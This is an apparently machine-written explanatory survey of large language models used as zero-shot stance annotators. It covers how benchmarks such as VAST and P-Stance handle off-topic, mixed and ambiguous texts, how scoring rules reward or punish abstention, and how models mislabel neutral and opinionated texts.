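# Large language models as zero-shot stance annotators: abstention, forced labels and inconsistency on off-topic or ambiguous text

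## What a stance label is, and which texts have none

Stance detection is the task of deciding from a text whether its author is in favour of a target, against it, or neither. The target can be a person, an organisation, a policy, a movement, a product or a factual claim. Political scientists and others who study public opinion label tweets, forum posts and news articles this way, then report the percentages for and against as a measurement. In recent years many of them have used large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama for the labelling, because these models can label a text from a plain written instruction.

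Researchers use large language models to label stance mostly because of cost. A conventional classifier needs hand-labelled training examples for every new topic, at least 1,000 to 2,000 according to an estimate cited by Burnham (2023) in *Stance Detection*. Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, wanted labels for 2.7 million Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war and had 1,057 hand-coded comments. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, reported that GPT-5.6 labelled 3,006 English texts for $3.90, and a smaller model did so for about ten cents. Small projects may not save much, because the hours spent writing and testing prompts can make hand coding cheaper, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*.

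Texts that take no side cause problems for stance annotation. People post questions, jokes, links and remarks about something else, and a keyword search collects them all. A model required to assign a stance to such a text will usually return one, and that label goes into the count.

### Stance, target and sentiment

A stance label records whether a reader can infer from a text that its author supports or opposes a target chosen in advance, or can infer neither. This definition, still a common one, comes from *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), for which people judged some 4,000 tweets. The text need not mention the target, so a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as against Donald Trump. A text has a stance only in relation to a target, and the phrasing of the target affects the label. For example, a tweet about the rights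 of pregnant women is in favour of "legalization of abortion" and against "pro-life movement".

Burnham defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stance, a public statement of an evaluation, from attitude, the evaluation a person privately holds. A label on a post describes the public statement. People also post to please their friends, and readers can't tell this from the post.

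A text's stance can differ from its sentiment, which is its positive or negative tone. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) gives the example of a tweet that says "It is so much fun having younger friends who are expecting babies", with the hashtag #chooselife. The tweet is cheerful but opposes legal abortion. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. Aldayel and Magdy found that only about 35 per cent of the tweets that favour their target in the 2016 dataset are positive in tone.

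Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They took human sentiment labels, which stand in for a perfect sentiment detector, and converted them into stance labels using the best available rule for each target. The converted labels scored 57.2 out of 100, while the winner of a public competition on the same tweets scored 67.8. The gap narrows to 53.1 against 56.0 when each target is scored separately and the scores are averaged. Sentiment therefore carries information about stance but falls well short of determining it.

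### From a text to a count

In a labelling run, the researcher chooses a target and pairs it with each text. The prompt contains this pair, instructions and a list of permitted labels, usually with a line defining each. The model returns a label and, in many set-ups, a written reason for it, called a rationale. A script extracts the label from each reply, and the researcher counts the labels. People also label a sample of the same texts by hand, and these reference labels are the standard for scoring the model.

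Labelling is zero-shot when the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples, and nobody has trained the model for the task. (Bhattacharya and colleagues use the word in its older sense, for a classifier applied to targets absent from its training data.) The simplest prompt tested in *Use of Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (Cruickshank and Ng, 2023) was a "task-only" prompt, which asked for a classification and little else. With it, one model scored 0.42 out of 1 on the 2016 tweets, and 0.66 when the prompt also included the kind of text and the target to judge.

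Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used an open-source model to label the stance of 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds read a sample together and agreed on rules, which went into the prompt. The model worked through six reasoning steps for each post and returned favour, against or neutral, with an explanation of one or two sentences. It labelled 31 per cent of the posts against, 12 per cent in favour and 57 per cent neutral. The abstract leads with the ratio of opponents to supporters, 2.6 to 1, which leaves out the neutral majority.

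### Five kinds of difficult text

Suppose the target is a proposal to ban cars from a town's Main Street, and the collection is everything residents posted that month.

The text "Can anyone recommend a plumber near the station?" clearly expresses no stance on the ban because it is off-topic.

"The council votes on the Main Street car ban on Tuesday at seven" is on topic but takes no position. Reports are harder to label when the news itself favours one side, as in "Shopkeepers have handed in a petition against the ban". Under Koyama and colleagues' rules, a post reporting that a town had rejected a data centre counts as against, and a post containing only statistics has no stance. Mohammad and colleagues likewise told their annotators to count a tweet that echoes someone else's view as sharing it. Such rules make coders consistent, but some of the 31 per cent "against" may then be people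 passing on the news. Classifiers also have trouble with reported opinions. *Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages* (2023), a study of news coverage of immigration, lists sentences about a third person's opinion among the cases its best model confused.

A mixed text both supports and opposes its target, so one label can't fully describe it. "I'd love café tables out on the road, but my mother can't walk that far from the car park" supports the ban and objects to it. One reader may decide that the objection outweighs the support, another that the two cancel out. Mohammad and colleagues regard a tweet granting Hillary Clinton "some strengths and some weaknesses" as evidence that its author is neutral, whereas the plumber post gives no such evidence.

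Some wording also supports two readings. "The ban should finish Main Street off nicely" could come from someone who thinks the ban will complete the street or from someone who thinks it will ruin the street. Both "favor" and "against" are defensible labels, and rereading the sentence does not settle the choice between them.

Someone who writes "Exactly what Dana said last night" has taken a side, probably a firm one, but only readers who know what Dana said can tell which. Burnham illustrates the effect on human labels with two tweets from the 2016 collection that both support the television network Univision, which had quarrelled with Trump. Annotators marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the quarrel. In Burnham's own data on Trump, two human coders disagreed on 19.5 per cent of the texts that named him and 34.0 per cent of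 those that did not. These figures include disagreement from every cause, but the difference is consistent with missing context causing much of it.

The distinction between the last two examples is not sharp, because a reader who knew the author could probably resolve the Main Street pun as well. In practice, it matters whether the researcher can supply context that makes the stance clear, such as the parent comment or the date.

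### Neutral, "cannot tell", refusals and unusable replies

Abstention means declining to assign a side. A model can abstain by labeling a text neutral, by answering "cannot tell", or by replying that no label fits. Neutral means the text is neither for nor against the target, whereas "cannot tell" means there is too little evidence to decide. The right label for the reply to Dana is "cannot tell", not neutral.

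A refusal differs from an abstention in that the model, or a filter in front of it, declines to do the task at all, usually because the content is sensitive. The general literature on language models often groups the two together. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that have no answer, counts "I don't know" and "I can't say" as abstaining. Grouping them suits question answering but is risky for counting opinions, because refusals may cluster on the angriest texts, which tend to have a clear stance. Li and colleagues had one refusal in 3,006 texts, when content screening blocked a request, and they scored it as an error rather than as neutral.

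Finally, the reply may not be one of the allowed labels. Cruickshank and Ng sometimes got "The stance is FOR" instead of "FOR", which a short script can fix. They also got blank spaces and fragments of their own prompt, which a script can't turn into labels, and they excluded the models that kept returning these from their results. Researchers now often restrict the reply to a fixed format, as Fang and colleagues recommend, so that the model can return only listed labels. This prevents malformed replies, but it forces a choice when no listed label fits the text. Where replies are still free-form, a script that labels every unreadable reply neutral will count refusals and formatting failures as undecided opinion.

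Even with clean output, one neutral label usually has to serve for all five kinds of difficult text. In Li and colleagues' instructions, neutral covers text with no discernible stance, unrelated text, text that merely reports, and text too ambiguous to call. Mixed texts and texts with missing context must also be labelled neutral, because no other label fits them. Other label sets are similar. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Reddit comments on misinformation, uses "Other" for neutral, off-topic and unrelated comments. *You See It, They Don't* (2026), a study of Instagram comments, includes those that are "factual or unrelated in tone" under "Neutral".

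Oded's training data for the third class, "Undefined", combined about 25,500 comments on the war that took no side with roughly 5,000 from unrelated discussions, which Oded added so that stray comments would not be assigned to one side of the conflict. This is a sensible precaution but, as Oded notes, it mixes off-topic cues with neutrality. Some 850,000 of the 2.7 million comments were labelled as taking a side. The remaining 1.85 million or so were labelled Undefined, and the label does not distinguish those that discuss the war from those that don't. A large neutral share could therefore reflect an undecided public or a loose keyword search.

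Some researchers split the class. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses separate Irrelevant and Neutral labels, and two of the five datasets that Cruickshank and Ng used have an "unrelated" label. These labels separate off-topic texts from the other four kinds, which still share one class.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

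Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with the reference labels in a confusion matrix, a table with one row per reference label and one column per model label. Here is an invented example for 100 posts about Main Street.

| | Model: favour | Model: against | Model: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: favour | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Reference: against | 1 | 26 | 3 | 30 |
| Reference: neutral | 11 | 9 | 40 | 60 |
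| Total | 20 | 35 | 45 | 100 |

The diagonal shows the matches, 8 + 26 + 40, so accuracy is 74 per cent. A study would publish the bottom row, where support for the ban is 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the reference labels. The excess comes mainly from the 11 neutral posts in the favour column.

F1 is calculated for one class at a time. For favour, precision is the share of the model's favour labels that are right, 8 of 20 or 0.40. Recall is the share of true favour posts that the model labelled favour, 8 of 10 or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here and is low if either precision or recall is low. The F1 is 0.80 for against and 0.76 for neutral. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.70, so the ten favour posts count as much as the sixty neutral ones.

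Oded instead weights each class by its size, which would give 0.75 for the same table. Mohammad and colleagues average favour and against only, which gives 0.67. Their measure gives no credit for a correct "neither", but labelling a neutral text as favour or against still lowers the score. Readers who compare F1 scores across studies without checking the averaging can easily mistake such a gap for a difference between models.

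Cohen's kappa measures how much better two labellers agree than they would by chance. In the table, the reference labels call 10 per cent of posts favour and the model calls 20 per cent favour, so labelling at random at those rates would produce agreement on favour 2 per cent of the time. Adding 10.5 per cent for against and 27 per cent for neutral gives an expected agreement of 39.5 per cent. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected, divided by one minus the expected, which here is (0.74 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.57. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Koyama and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.786 between their two human reviewers and treated it as the practical ceiling for any model. Their best model reached 83 per cent of that value.

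Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Chance disagreement is estimated from all the labels pooled together. On this table alpha is also 0.57. Its advantage is that it handles any number of coders, texts that some coders skipped, and ordered scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

All of these measure agreement with somebody's labels, but they don't show why labels disagree. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, tested a model on sorting reports of political violence into twelve event types. It did worst on the leftover class, "Other", with an F1 of 0.404. They could not tell from the score alone whether the model had misread the reports or the written coding rules had never clearly defined the class. They also cite a coding scheme for politicians' statements about European summits. Its original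 team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion. Independent coders who worked only from the published rules, as a zero-shot model would, reached about 0.43.

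## How benchmarks treat texts without a stance

Most published figures on how well language models detect stance come from a few benchmarks, which are public sets of texts with reference labels that researchers use to compare models. A high score is evidence that a model handles texts without a stance well only if the benchmark contains such texts and the scoring rule counts them. The table describes five widely used benchmarks. The counts come mainly from *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents* (2023) and *B-CARE* (2026), and the ZS-CSD counts come from Li and colleagues.

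| Dataset | Items | Labels | The no-stance class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | 4,870 English tweets, 6 targets | favour, against, none | 26 per cent; annotators' labels |
| VAST | 18,545 pairs of a reader comment and a topic | pro, con, neutral | 23 per cent; nearly all from random pairing |
| P-Stance | 21,574 English tweets, 3 politicians | favour, against | absent |
| COVID-19-Stance | 6,133 English tweets, 4 targets | favour, against, none | 37 per cent of the test set; annotators' labels |
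| ZS-CSD | Chinese conversations, 2,584 test records | favour, against, neutral | messages with no expressed stance or unrelated to the target |

### Labels that people assigned

Mohammad and colleagues prepared their tweet dataset for SemEval-2016 Task 6, a public competition. Annotators marked a few tweets as neutral, meaning that the tweet dealt with the target but its author's side was unclear. Mohammad and colleagues merged these into "none", so that class contains both off-topic and on-topic texts. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) reprints one of the climate tweets, a joke about moving to Antarctica to become more "chill".

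The share of "none" tweets varies by target, from 18 per cent for the feminist movement to 37 per cent for Donald Trump. The standard test set omits Trump, and 230 of its 1,249 tweets (18 per cent) are labelled "none". On climate change, 36 per cent of the tweets have no stance and only 26 of 564 are against, so any score for "against" on that target is based on very few tweets.

COVID-19-Stance covers Anthony Fauci, face masks, stay-at-home orders and school closures. "None" is the largest class in its test set, with 294 tweets, compared with 263 in favour and 243 against.

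P-Stance contains tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, each labelled as for or against the politician. A model that abstains by labelling a tweet neutral is therefore always marked wrong. A researcher who searches for tweets containing "Biden" will find many that take no side, and P-Stance has no label for these.

In ZS-CSD, the model judges the last message of a conversation and also sees the earlier ones. The earlier messages give context for replies like "Exactly what Dana said last night", which would be unclear on their own in a tweet dataset.

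None of the five benchmarks has a label for mixed texts, but a smaller dataset does. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) describes its 764 pairs of a claim and a newspaper opinion article, 9 per cent of which are labelled "balanced".

Annotators sometimes label a text as taking a side when it doesn't. Another reprinted example is a retweet reporting a new lockdown in New York, whose author had been planning to leave the city with a friend. Its reference label for the target "lockdown in New York State" is favour. Neutral seems the better answer, but a model that gives it is marked wrong.

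### How VAST got its neutral class

VAST (Varied Stance Topics) is the main English benchmark for judging stance on many unfamiliar topics. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, built it from reader comments on the *New York Times* debate pages. Most of its neutral items pair a comment with an unrelated topic.

Allaway and McKeown first used a program to extract a noun phrase from the position statement attached to each comment. Three crowd workers then read each comment with its extracted topic and rated the stance on a five-point scale, which Allaway and McKeown reduced to pro, con and neutral. Workers could replace a topic that made no sense. This produced only 350 neutral examples. Allaway and McKeown attribute the shortage to the source corpus, which had no neutral stances. The workers may also have contributed, because they tended to choose a side even on topics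 as vague as "everyone" and corrected the topic only 30 per cent of the time.

To fill the neutral class, Allaway and McKeown generated 3,984 more examples automatically. For each comment paired with an extracted or corrected topic, they gave the comment a new topic with probability one half, drawn at random from the dataset. They checked that the new topic shared no words with the old one or with any other topic that annotators had seen or listed for that comment. For example, a comment from a reader who likes looking up health issues online is in favour of "medical websites" and neutral on "home schoolers".

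About 92 per cent of the neutral class is therefore synthetic, and nearly all of these examples are off-topic because of how they were made. The class has very few news reports, mixed opinions or ambiguous remarks. Some of its neutral labels are probably wrong, because a comment can imply a view on a topic without naming it. Allaway and McKeown count 1,231 test examples labelled pro or con in which the topic phrase never appears in the comment.

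Off-topic pairs of this kind are easy to spot. On topics absent from the training data, the best model in the 2020 paper had an F1 of 0.55 on pro and 0.59 on con. Its average over all three classes was 0.67, which implies a neutral F1 of about 0.86.

Zhao and Caragea (2024) built *EZ-STANCE*, a set of 47,316 tweet-target pairs, partly to fix this. In the half whose targets are noun phrases, annotators picked the targets from the tweet itself. For example, one tweet asks sarcastically whether people should hide from the virus "under their beds in a zip lock bag", and its author is neutral on zip lock bags. Zhao and Caragea trained the same classifier on each dataset and tested it on both. These are its F1 scores on the neutral class alone.

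| | Tested on VAST | Tested on EZ-STANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on VAST | 0.921 | 0.167 |
| Trained on EZ-STANCE | 0.309 | 0.597 |

Zhao and Caragea conclude that their neutral class is harder and closer to real data, and the top row supports this. But a model that has learned the harder version of a task should do well on the easier one, so the 0.309 is hard to explain by difficulty alone. More likely, the two classes label different things. In VAST, neutral mostly means that the topic has nothing to do with the text, while in EZ-STANCE it means that the text mentions the topic without judging it, so a classifier trained on one has seen few examples of the other.

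A language model working from written instructions has not been through this training, so it can't have picked up the shortcut that way. Its neutral score on VAST still mostly measures whether it notices that a comment is unrelated to the target, as when a comment about algebra grades is paired with medical websites. Neutral was the best class for Li and colleagues' strongest general-purpose model on VAST and its worst on ZS-CSD, which fits this reading.

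Later papers often don't mention how VAST's neutral examples were constructed, though *OpenStance* (2022) notes that their topics are random. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey, describes the neutral examples as comments that convey no clear stance. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes VAST as expert-annotated and treats its neutral label as equivalent to SemEval's "none". Someone who read only the last two papers would think that people had judged the neutral comments.

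### Two neutral items or a whole class

Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Common Ground*, tested six language models on VAST before using them to detect agreement in simulated meetings. They report a VAST test set of 676 examples, with 349 pro, 324 con and only 2 neutral, although these counts add up to 675. Li and colleagues also call their data the VAST test set, but they used 3,006 records and scored neutral as a full class.

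The official test set has 3,006 records. Zhao and Caragea count 1,460 that concern the 600 topics absent from the training data, and researchers often report results on those records alone. *A Logically Consistent Chain-of-Thought Approach for Stance Detection* (2023) gives the size of the test set as 600 samples, but 600 is the number of topics. Reported test set sizes are therefore a poor guide to what a model was tested on.

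The 676 examples are probably a subset without the synthetic pairs. In Allaway and McKeown's breakdown by data type, the comments with their original extracted topics are 49 per cent pro and 51 per cent con, with almost no neutral items. A test set of these alone would look much like the one Heller and colleagues describe. They do not mention any filtering, so this is an inference from the numbers.

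The lack of neutral texts greatly affects the scores. Heller and colleagues averaged F1 over three classes, so two neutral texts determined a third of the result. Their best model on this test, Llama 3 70B, had an F1 of 0.709 on con and zero on neutral, for an average of 0.457. Averaged over pro and con only, the same answers would score 0.69. They compared the 0.457 with a score of 0.666 for the best 2020 model, which had been tested on a set full of easy neutral items. The older model has the higher average, but the newer one is ahead on pro and con. Heller and colleagues notice the imbalance and reasonably give the neutral class little weight, but their test can't show whether any of the six models recognises a comment with no stance.

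### Texts that never reach the test

The missing class in P-Stance is obvious from the label list, but filtering before the test is harder to see. One widely reused task asks for the stance of tweets on Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It keeps only tweets that coders judged relevant and labelled unanimously, which removes off-topic texts and most ambiguous ones. Accuracy on the remaining tweets will probably be higher than on everything a keyword search returns, which is what researchers usually have to label.

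Other sets are balanced by design. For the second half of EZ-STANCE, one annotator read each tweet and wrote three claims: one that the tweet supports, one that it opposes and one on which it is neutral. The result was 9,457 favour, 9,454 against and 9,452 neutral pairs. When a second group labelled a sample of them blind, the two groups agreed 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are clean but weak evidence that stance is easy to judge, because the annotators wrote the claims to have a clear answer. The equal thirds also do not show what share of real texts take no side.

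Researchers who reuse a benchmark often cut it further. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* reduced VAST from 18,545 examples to 5,100 to get one target per text. Where a comment had several versions of a topic with different stances, it kept only the most frequent stance. This is a sensible way to get a single label, but it removes some of the comments whose stance changes with the wording of the topic.

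Some papers also drop whole targets. *EDDA* (2024) drops the atheism and climate tweets from SemEval, citing data quality, and *Stanceformer* (2024) drops climate because its labels are so lopsided. In *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents*, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt scored 9 out of 100 on atheism, 31 on climate, and between 45 and 69 on the other four targets. The reasons for dropping atheism and climate may be good, but an average over the other four leaves out the two targets on which plain prompting did worst.

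### What the scoring rule does with a wrong side

Suppose a test has 100 texts, of which 40 favour the target, 40 oppose it and 20 take no side. A model labels all 80 opinionated texts correctly. It never abstains, and it labels 10 of the other 20 as favour and 10 as against.

For favour, precision is 40 of 50 and recall is 40 of 40, so F1 is 0.89. F1 for against is the same. For neutral, the model labels none of the 20 texts correctly, so F1 is 0.

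The same model answers get a different score under each benchmark design. A benchmark with only two classes leaves out the 20 texts without a stance, and the model scores 1.00. If the benchmark has three classes but averages F1 over only favour and against, the score is 0.89. If the average also includes neutral, which has an F1 of 0, the score is (0.89 + 0.89 + 0) / 3, or 0.59.

Two variants of the example show what the rules reward. In the first, the model labels all 20 no-stance texts as favour. In the second, it labels those 20 correctly but mislabels 10 favour texts and 10 against texts as neutral.

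| Scoring rule | Splits the 20 evenly | Gives all 20 to favour | Abstains too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Average of favour and against | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Average of all three classes | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Each model makes 20 mistakes on the 100 texts. The cautious model ranks last under the first two rules and first under the third. The models in the first two columns get nearly the same scores, although one model's labels give a tie between supporters and opponents and the other's give a lead of 60 to 40. F1 measures errors text by text, but the accuracy of an opinion count depends on whether those errors cancel out.

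Researchers use both averages, sometimes in the same table. By convention, they score SemEval and P-Stance on favour and against only, and VAST on all three classes. *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents* follows this convention, so its VAST and SemEval columns measure different things. *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (2023) reports both averages for RoBERTa, a smaller language model, after training it on each dataset separately.

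| Dataset | Favour and against | All three classes |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| VAST | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19-Stance | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| P-Stance | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Including the neutral class in the average F1 raises the VAST score by seven points, as expected, because that class is full of unrelated pairs. It lowers the P-Stance score by 14 points. P-Stance should not have a third class, but this version has 2,374 test tweets, while *B-CARE* reports 2,157. The extra tweets presumably include some without a stance. If there were none, the neutral F1 would be zero, and the 0.77 average for the other two classes would give a three-class average of about 0.51 rather than 0.63.

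A two-class benchmark can also force a choice through its scoring. *OpenStance* tested a three-class model on Perspectrum, a set of claims from debating websites labelled only support or oppose. It counted an answer as support whenever the model gave "oppose" a probability below one third. Under this rule, a text the model rates as 60 per cent neutral, 30 per cent oppose and 10 per cent support counts as support.

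### Test sets that models may have read

The labelled files for these benchmarks are on the public web, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. A model may therefore have seen the test texts and their labels during training, a problem called contamination. It could then score well by recalling the labels, and the score would overstate its accuracy on unlabelled texts.

*Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* lists possible memorisation of test labels as a limitation of its tests on eight models, but doesn't measure it. The paper maintains that the tests still count as zero-shot because the models had no training on this particular task. That is a fair use of the term, but memorisation could still inflate the scores, since a model can return a memorised label without task training.

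A benchmark's age gives some idea of the risk that models have memorised it. SemEval-2016 has been public for a decade, and VAST had been public for almost six years when Li and colleagues ran their tests in September 2026. Comparing scores on old and new benchmarks does not show how large the effect is, because the benchmarks also differ in language, length and the meaning of neutral. Mistakes in the reference labels would be a better test. The instructions alone give a model little reason to label the New York lockdown retweet favourable, so a model that reproduces many such mistakes has probably memorised the labels.

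People who want to count opinions can test the model on a hand-labeled random sample of their own collection, preferably of texts posted after the model's training data ends. The model can't have seen those labels, and the sample will contain no-stance texts in roughly the same proportion as the search results.

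## How often models use the neutral label, and when they refuse

Even when a neutral label is available, a model can assign a side to a text that takes none, or label an opinionated text neutral. Strong models from 2026 still make both errors often, in proportions that vary widely between models.

Li and colleagues ran the most recent comparison in September 2026, testing five systems on VAST and ZS-CSD. Four were general-purpose language models with reasoning modes switched off. The fifth was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks one option from a fixed list instead of writing text. The first two number columns below give F1 on the neutral class out of 100, and the other three count errors on the 2,584 ZS-CSD messages.

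| System | Neutral F1, VAST | Neutral F1, ZS-CSD | Favour–against errors | Favour–neutral errors | Against–neutral errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 82.05 | 58.67 | 35 | 301 | 319 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.91 | 63.99 | 101 | 306 | 303 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.00 | 64.89 | 275 | 368 | 435 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 81.97 | 61.42 | 462 | 232 | 479 |
| Jev | 83.92 | 59.04 | 373 | 304 | 398 |

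On VAST, all five systems scored highest on the neutral class, as expected when most of the neutral items are random pairings. Neutral scores were 14 to 25 points lower on ZS-CSD, where GPT-5.6 had the best overall score but the worst neutral score.

GPT-5.6 almost never confused support with opposition on ZS-CSD. About 95 per cent of its errors (620 of 655) involved the neutral label, as did 86 per cent of Claude's (609 of 710). For the other three systems the share was between 61 and 74 per cent. The stronger models can mostly tell which side a message is on, but they still have trouble deciding whether it takes a side at all.

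### Working out the direction of the errors

The error counts above do not show which of the two labels was correct, so a favour–neutral error could be a supportive message labelled neutral or a neutral message labelled supportive. Combining the counts with the F1 scores narrows the possibilities considerably.

F1 for neutral is twice the number of correct neutral labels, divided by the number of neutral labels the model gave plus the number in the reference. Solving this for each model gives 440 correct neutral labels for GPT-5.6 and 742 for DeepSeek. The test set must contain at least 742 neutral messages, so GPT-5.6 assigned a side to at least 302 of them, or 41 per cent. DeepSeek surely missed some neutral messages too, so the true figure for GPT-5.6 is probably higher.

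DeepSeek erred the other way. The test set contains at most 1,060 neutral messages (GPT-5.6's 440 correct ones plus all 620 of its neutral errors), so at least 485 of DeepSeek's 803 neutral errors were opinionated messages that it labelled neutral. However many messages were truly neutral, DeepSeek used the neutral label 787 more times than GPT-5.6 did, a difference equal to 30 per cent of all the messages. A researcher counting opinions in these conversations would get very different counts from the two models.

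Both models received the same definition of neutral, but GPT-5.6 received up to 100 messages per request and DeepSeek received one at a time. This difference may account for part of the gap.

*Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the ZS-CSD dataset, had earlier reported that GPT-3.5 scored 53.84 on neutral and only 28.04 on favour. It suggested that the cause might be pretraining, or safety training that steers a model towards neutral-sounding answers. GPT-5.6 is much better at recognising support, scoring 82.70 on favour, but it still has difficulty with neutral messages, where it scores only about five points more than GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 paper describes its class scores as accuracy and Li and colleagues report F1.

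### Neutral texts labelled as taking a side

Positive or negative wording is a common reason for a model to find a stance where there is none. *POLITISKY24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) labelled the stance of 8,467 users of the social network Bluesky towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, treating each user as a whole rather than labelling each post. A search program picked the five posts that looked most supportive of the candidate and the five that looked most opposed, and a language model read them and answered "Favor", "Against" or "Neither". For comparison, three experts labelled 446 users by hand.

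The best model Rostami and colleagues tried, DeepSeek-V3, matched the experts 81.2 per cent of the time. It was right on 91.4 per cent of the users who opposed a candidate and 75.7 per cent of those in favour, but on only 66.8 per cent of those with no stance. It labelled 19.2 per cent of the no-stance users as in favour, which leaves 14 per cent labelled as against. Rostami and colleagues attribute the tilt towards favour to positive language. The model sometimes labelled users as supporters when they quoted a candidate without comment or shared good news about the campaign.

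The design probably made this worse. The search step selected the posts that looked most like a stance, so the model saw the least neutral posts of a user who mostly shared news. The prompt also told the model not to answer "Neither" for users who mixed critical posts with mild ones. Its template for users with relevant posts offered only "Against" and "Favor" as answers, although another line of the prompt listed "Neither" as a permitted value, so the template had no suitable answer for a user who shared campaign news without taking a stance. The 66.8 per cent therefore partly reflects this prompt.

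Rostami and colleagues also went through all the mismatches between the model and the experts, for every class, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, especially about sarcasm and irony | 32.9% |
| Posts open to more than one valid reading | 24.6% |
| Poor choice of posts by the search program | 21.0% |
| Other causes | 21.5% |

In most of the other cases, the model missed clear evidence in the posts it had, such as a statement that the user had voted for Harris. In some others, it failed to interpret a symbol, such as a blue heart with a wave emoji, which signals support for the Democrats.

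About a quarter of the "errors" are thus cases where a careful reader could side with the model. One user hated Harris but planned to vote for her, reasoning that her government would be easier to deal with than Trump's. The model labelled the text favour because of the vote, while the experts labelled it neither. The text is mixed in the sense used earlier, and better reasoning would not produce agreement on it.

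The experts' sample also came from users who had posted particular hashtags, which for the "Neither" group were about news, art or general politics. Users who post explicit hashtags probably have clearer positions than most, so the model might do worse on ordinary users.

*StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic posts, found that newer models err in the same direction. The most widespread failure was labelling neutral, informational or irrelevant posts as favour or against. Entrants used GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, among others, and some combined several models' votes or added background notes about the target. The error analysis pools these systems with small Arabic models that entrants trained for the task, so it does not show how much each kind contributed to the errors. The results still suggest that the problem is not specific to English or to one badly designed prompt.

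### Opinionated texts labelled neutral

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found the reverse when testing three small open models (7 billion parameters each) on 280 tweets about abortion from the SemEval-2016 dataset. The reference labels are 67.5 per cent against, 16.4 per cent in favour and 16.1 per cent with no stance.

Each model labelled the tweets under four prompts. The plain prompt contained only the task. The safety prompt told the model it was a responsible assistant "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm". The function prompt told it to act as a deterministic text-classification function with no opinions, and the reasoning prompt let it think briefly before answering. The table shows the percentage of tweets each model labelled as against abortion. The correct figure was 67.5%.

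| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Every figure in the table understates the share of tweets that oppose abortion, by 14 to 43 percentage points. Kotte reports that the models mostly labelled the missing tweets "none". Under the plain prompt, Mistral and Qwen must each have mislabelled at least 66 of the 189 opposing tweets, and Zephyr at least 111. Someone using Zephyr with this prompt would conclude that about a quarter of all the tweets oppose abortion, when two thirds do.

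No prompt fixed the problem for all three models. Asking for reasoning brought Mistral ten points closer to the truth but moved Qwen three points further away. The safety wording lowered Mistral's figure by seven points and raised Qwen's by two. With test sets this small, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but Mistral's 17-point range probably isn't.

Kotte's other results don't fit well with the natural explanation that safety training makes models reluctant to attribute strong views to people. The same Mistral and Qwen models that held back from assigning a stance on abortion labelled 75 and 71 per cent of a set of tweets as hate speech, arguably a more serious charge, when the reference figure was 43 per cent. Kotte does not claim a cause, because the three models differ in base model, data and training method all at once.

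### Model size, topic and dataset

The Bluesky study and the abortion audit reach opposite results. The reason for the difference matters because, if small models overuse the neutral label and large ones don't, researchers can solve the problem by paying for a larger model.

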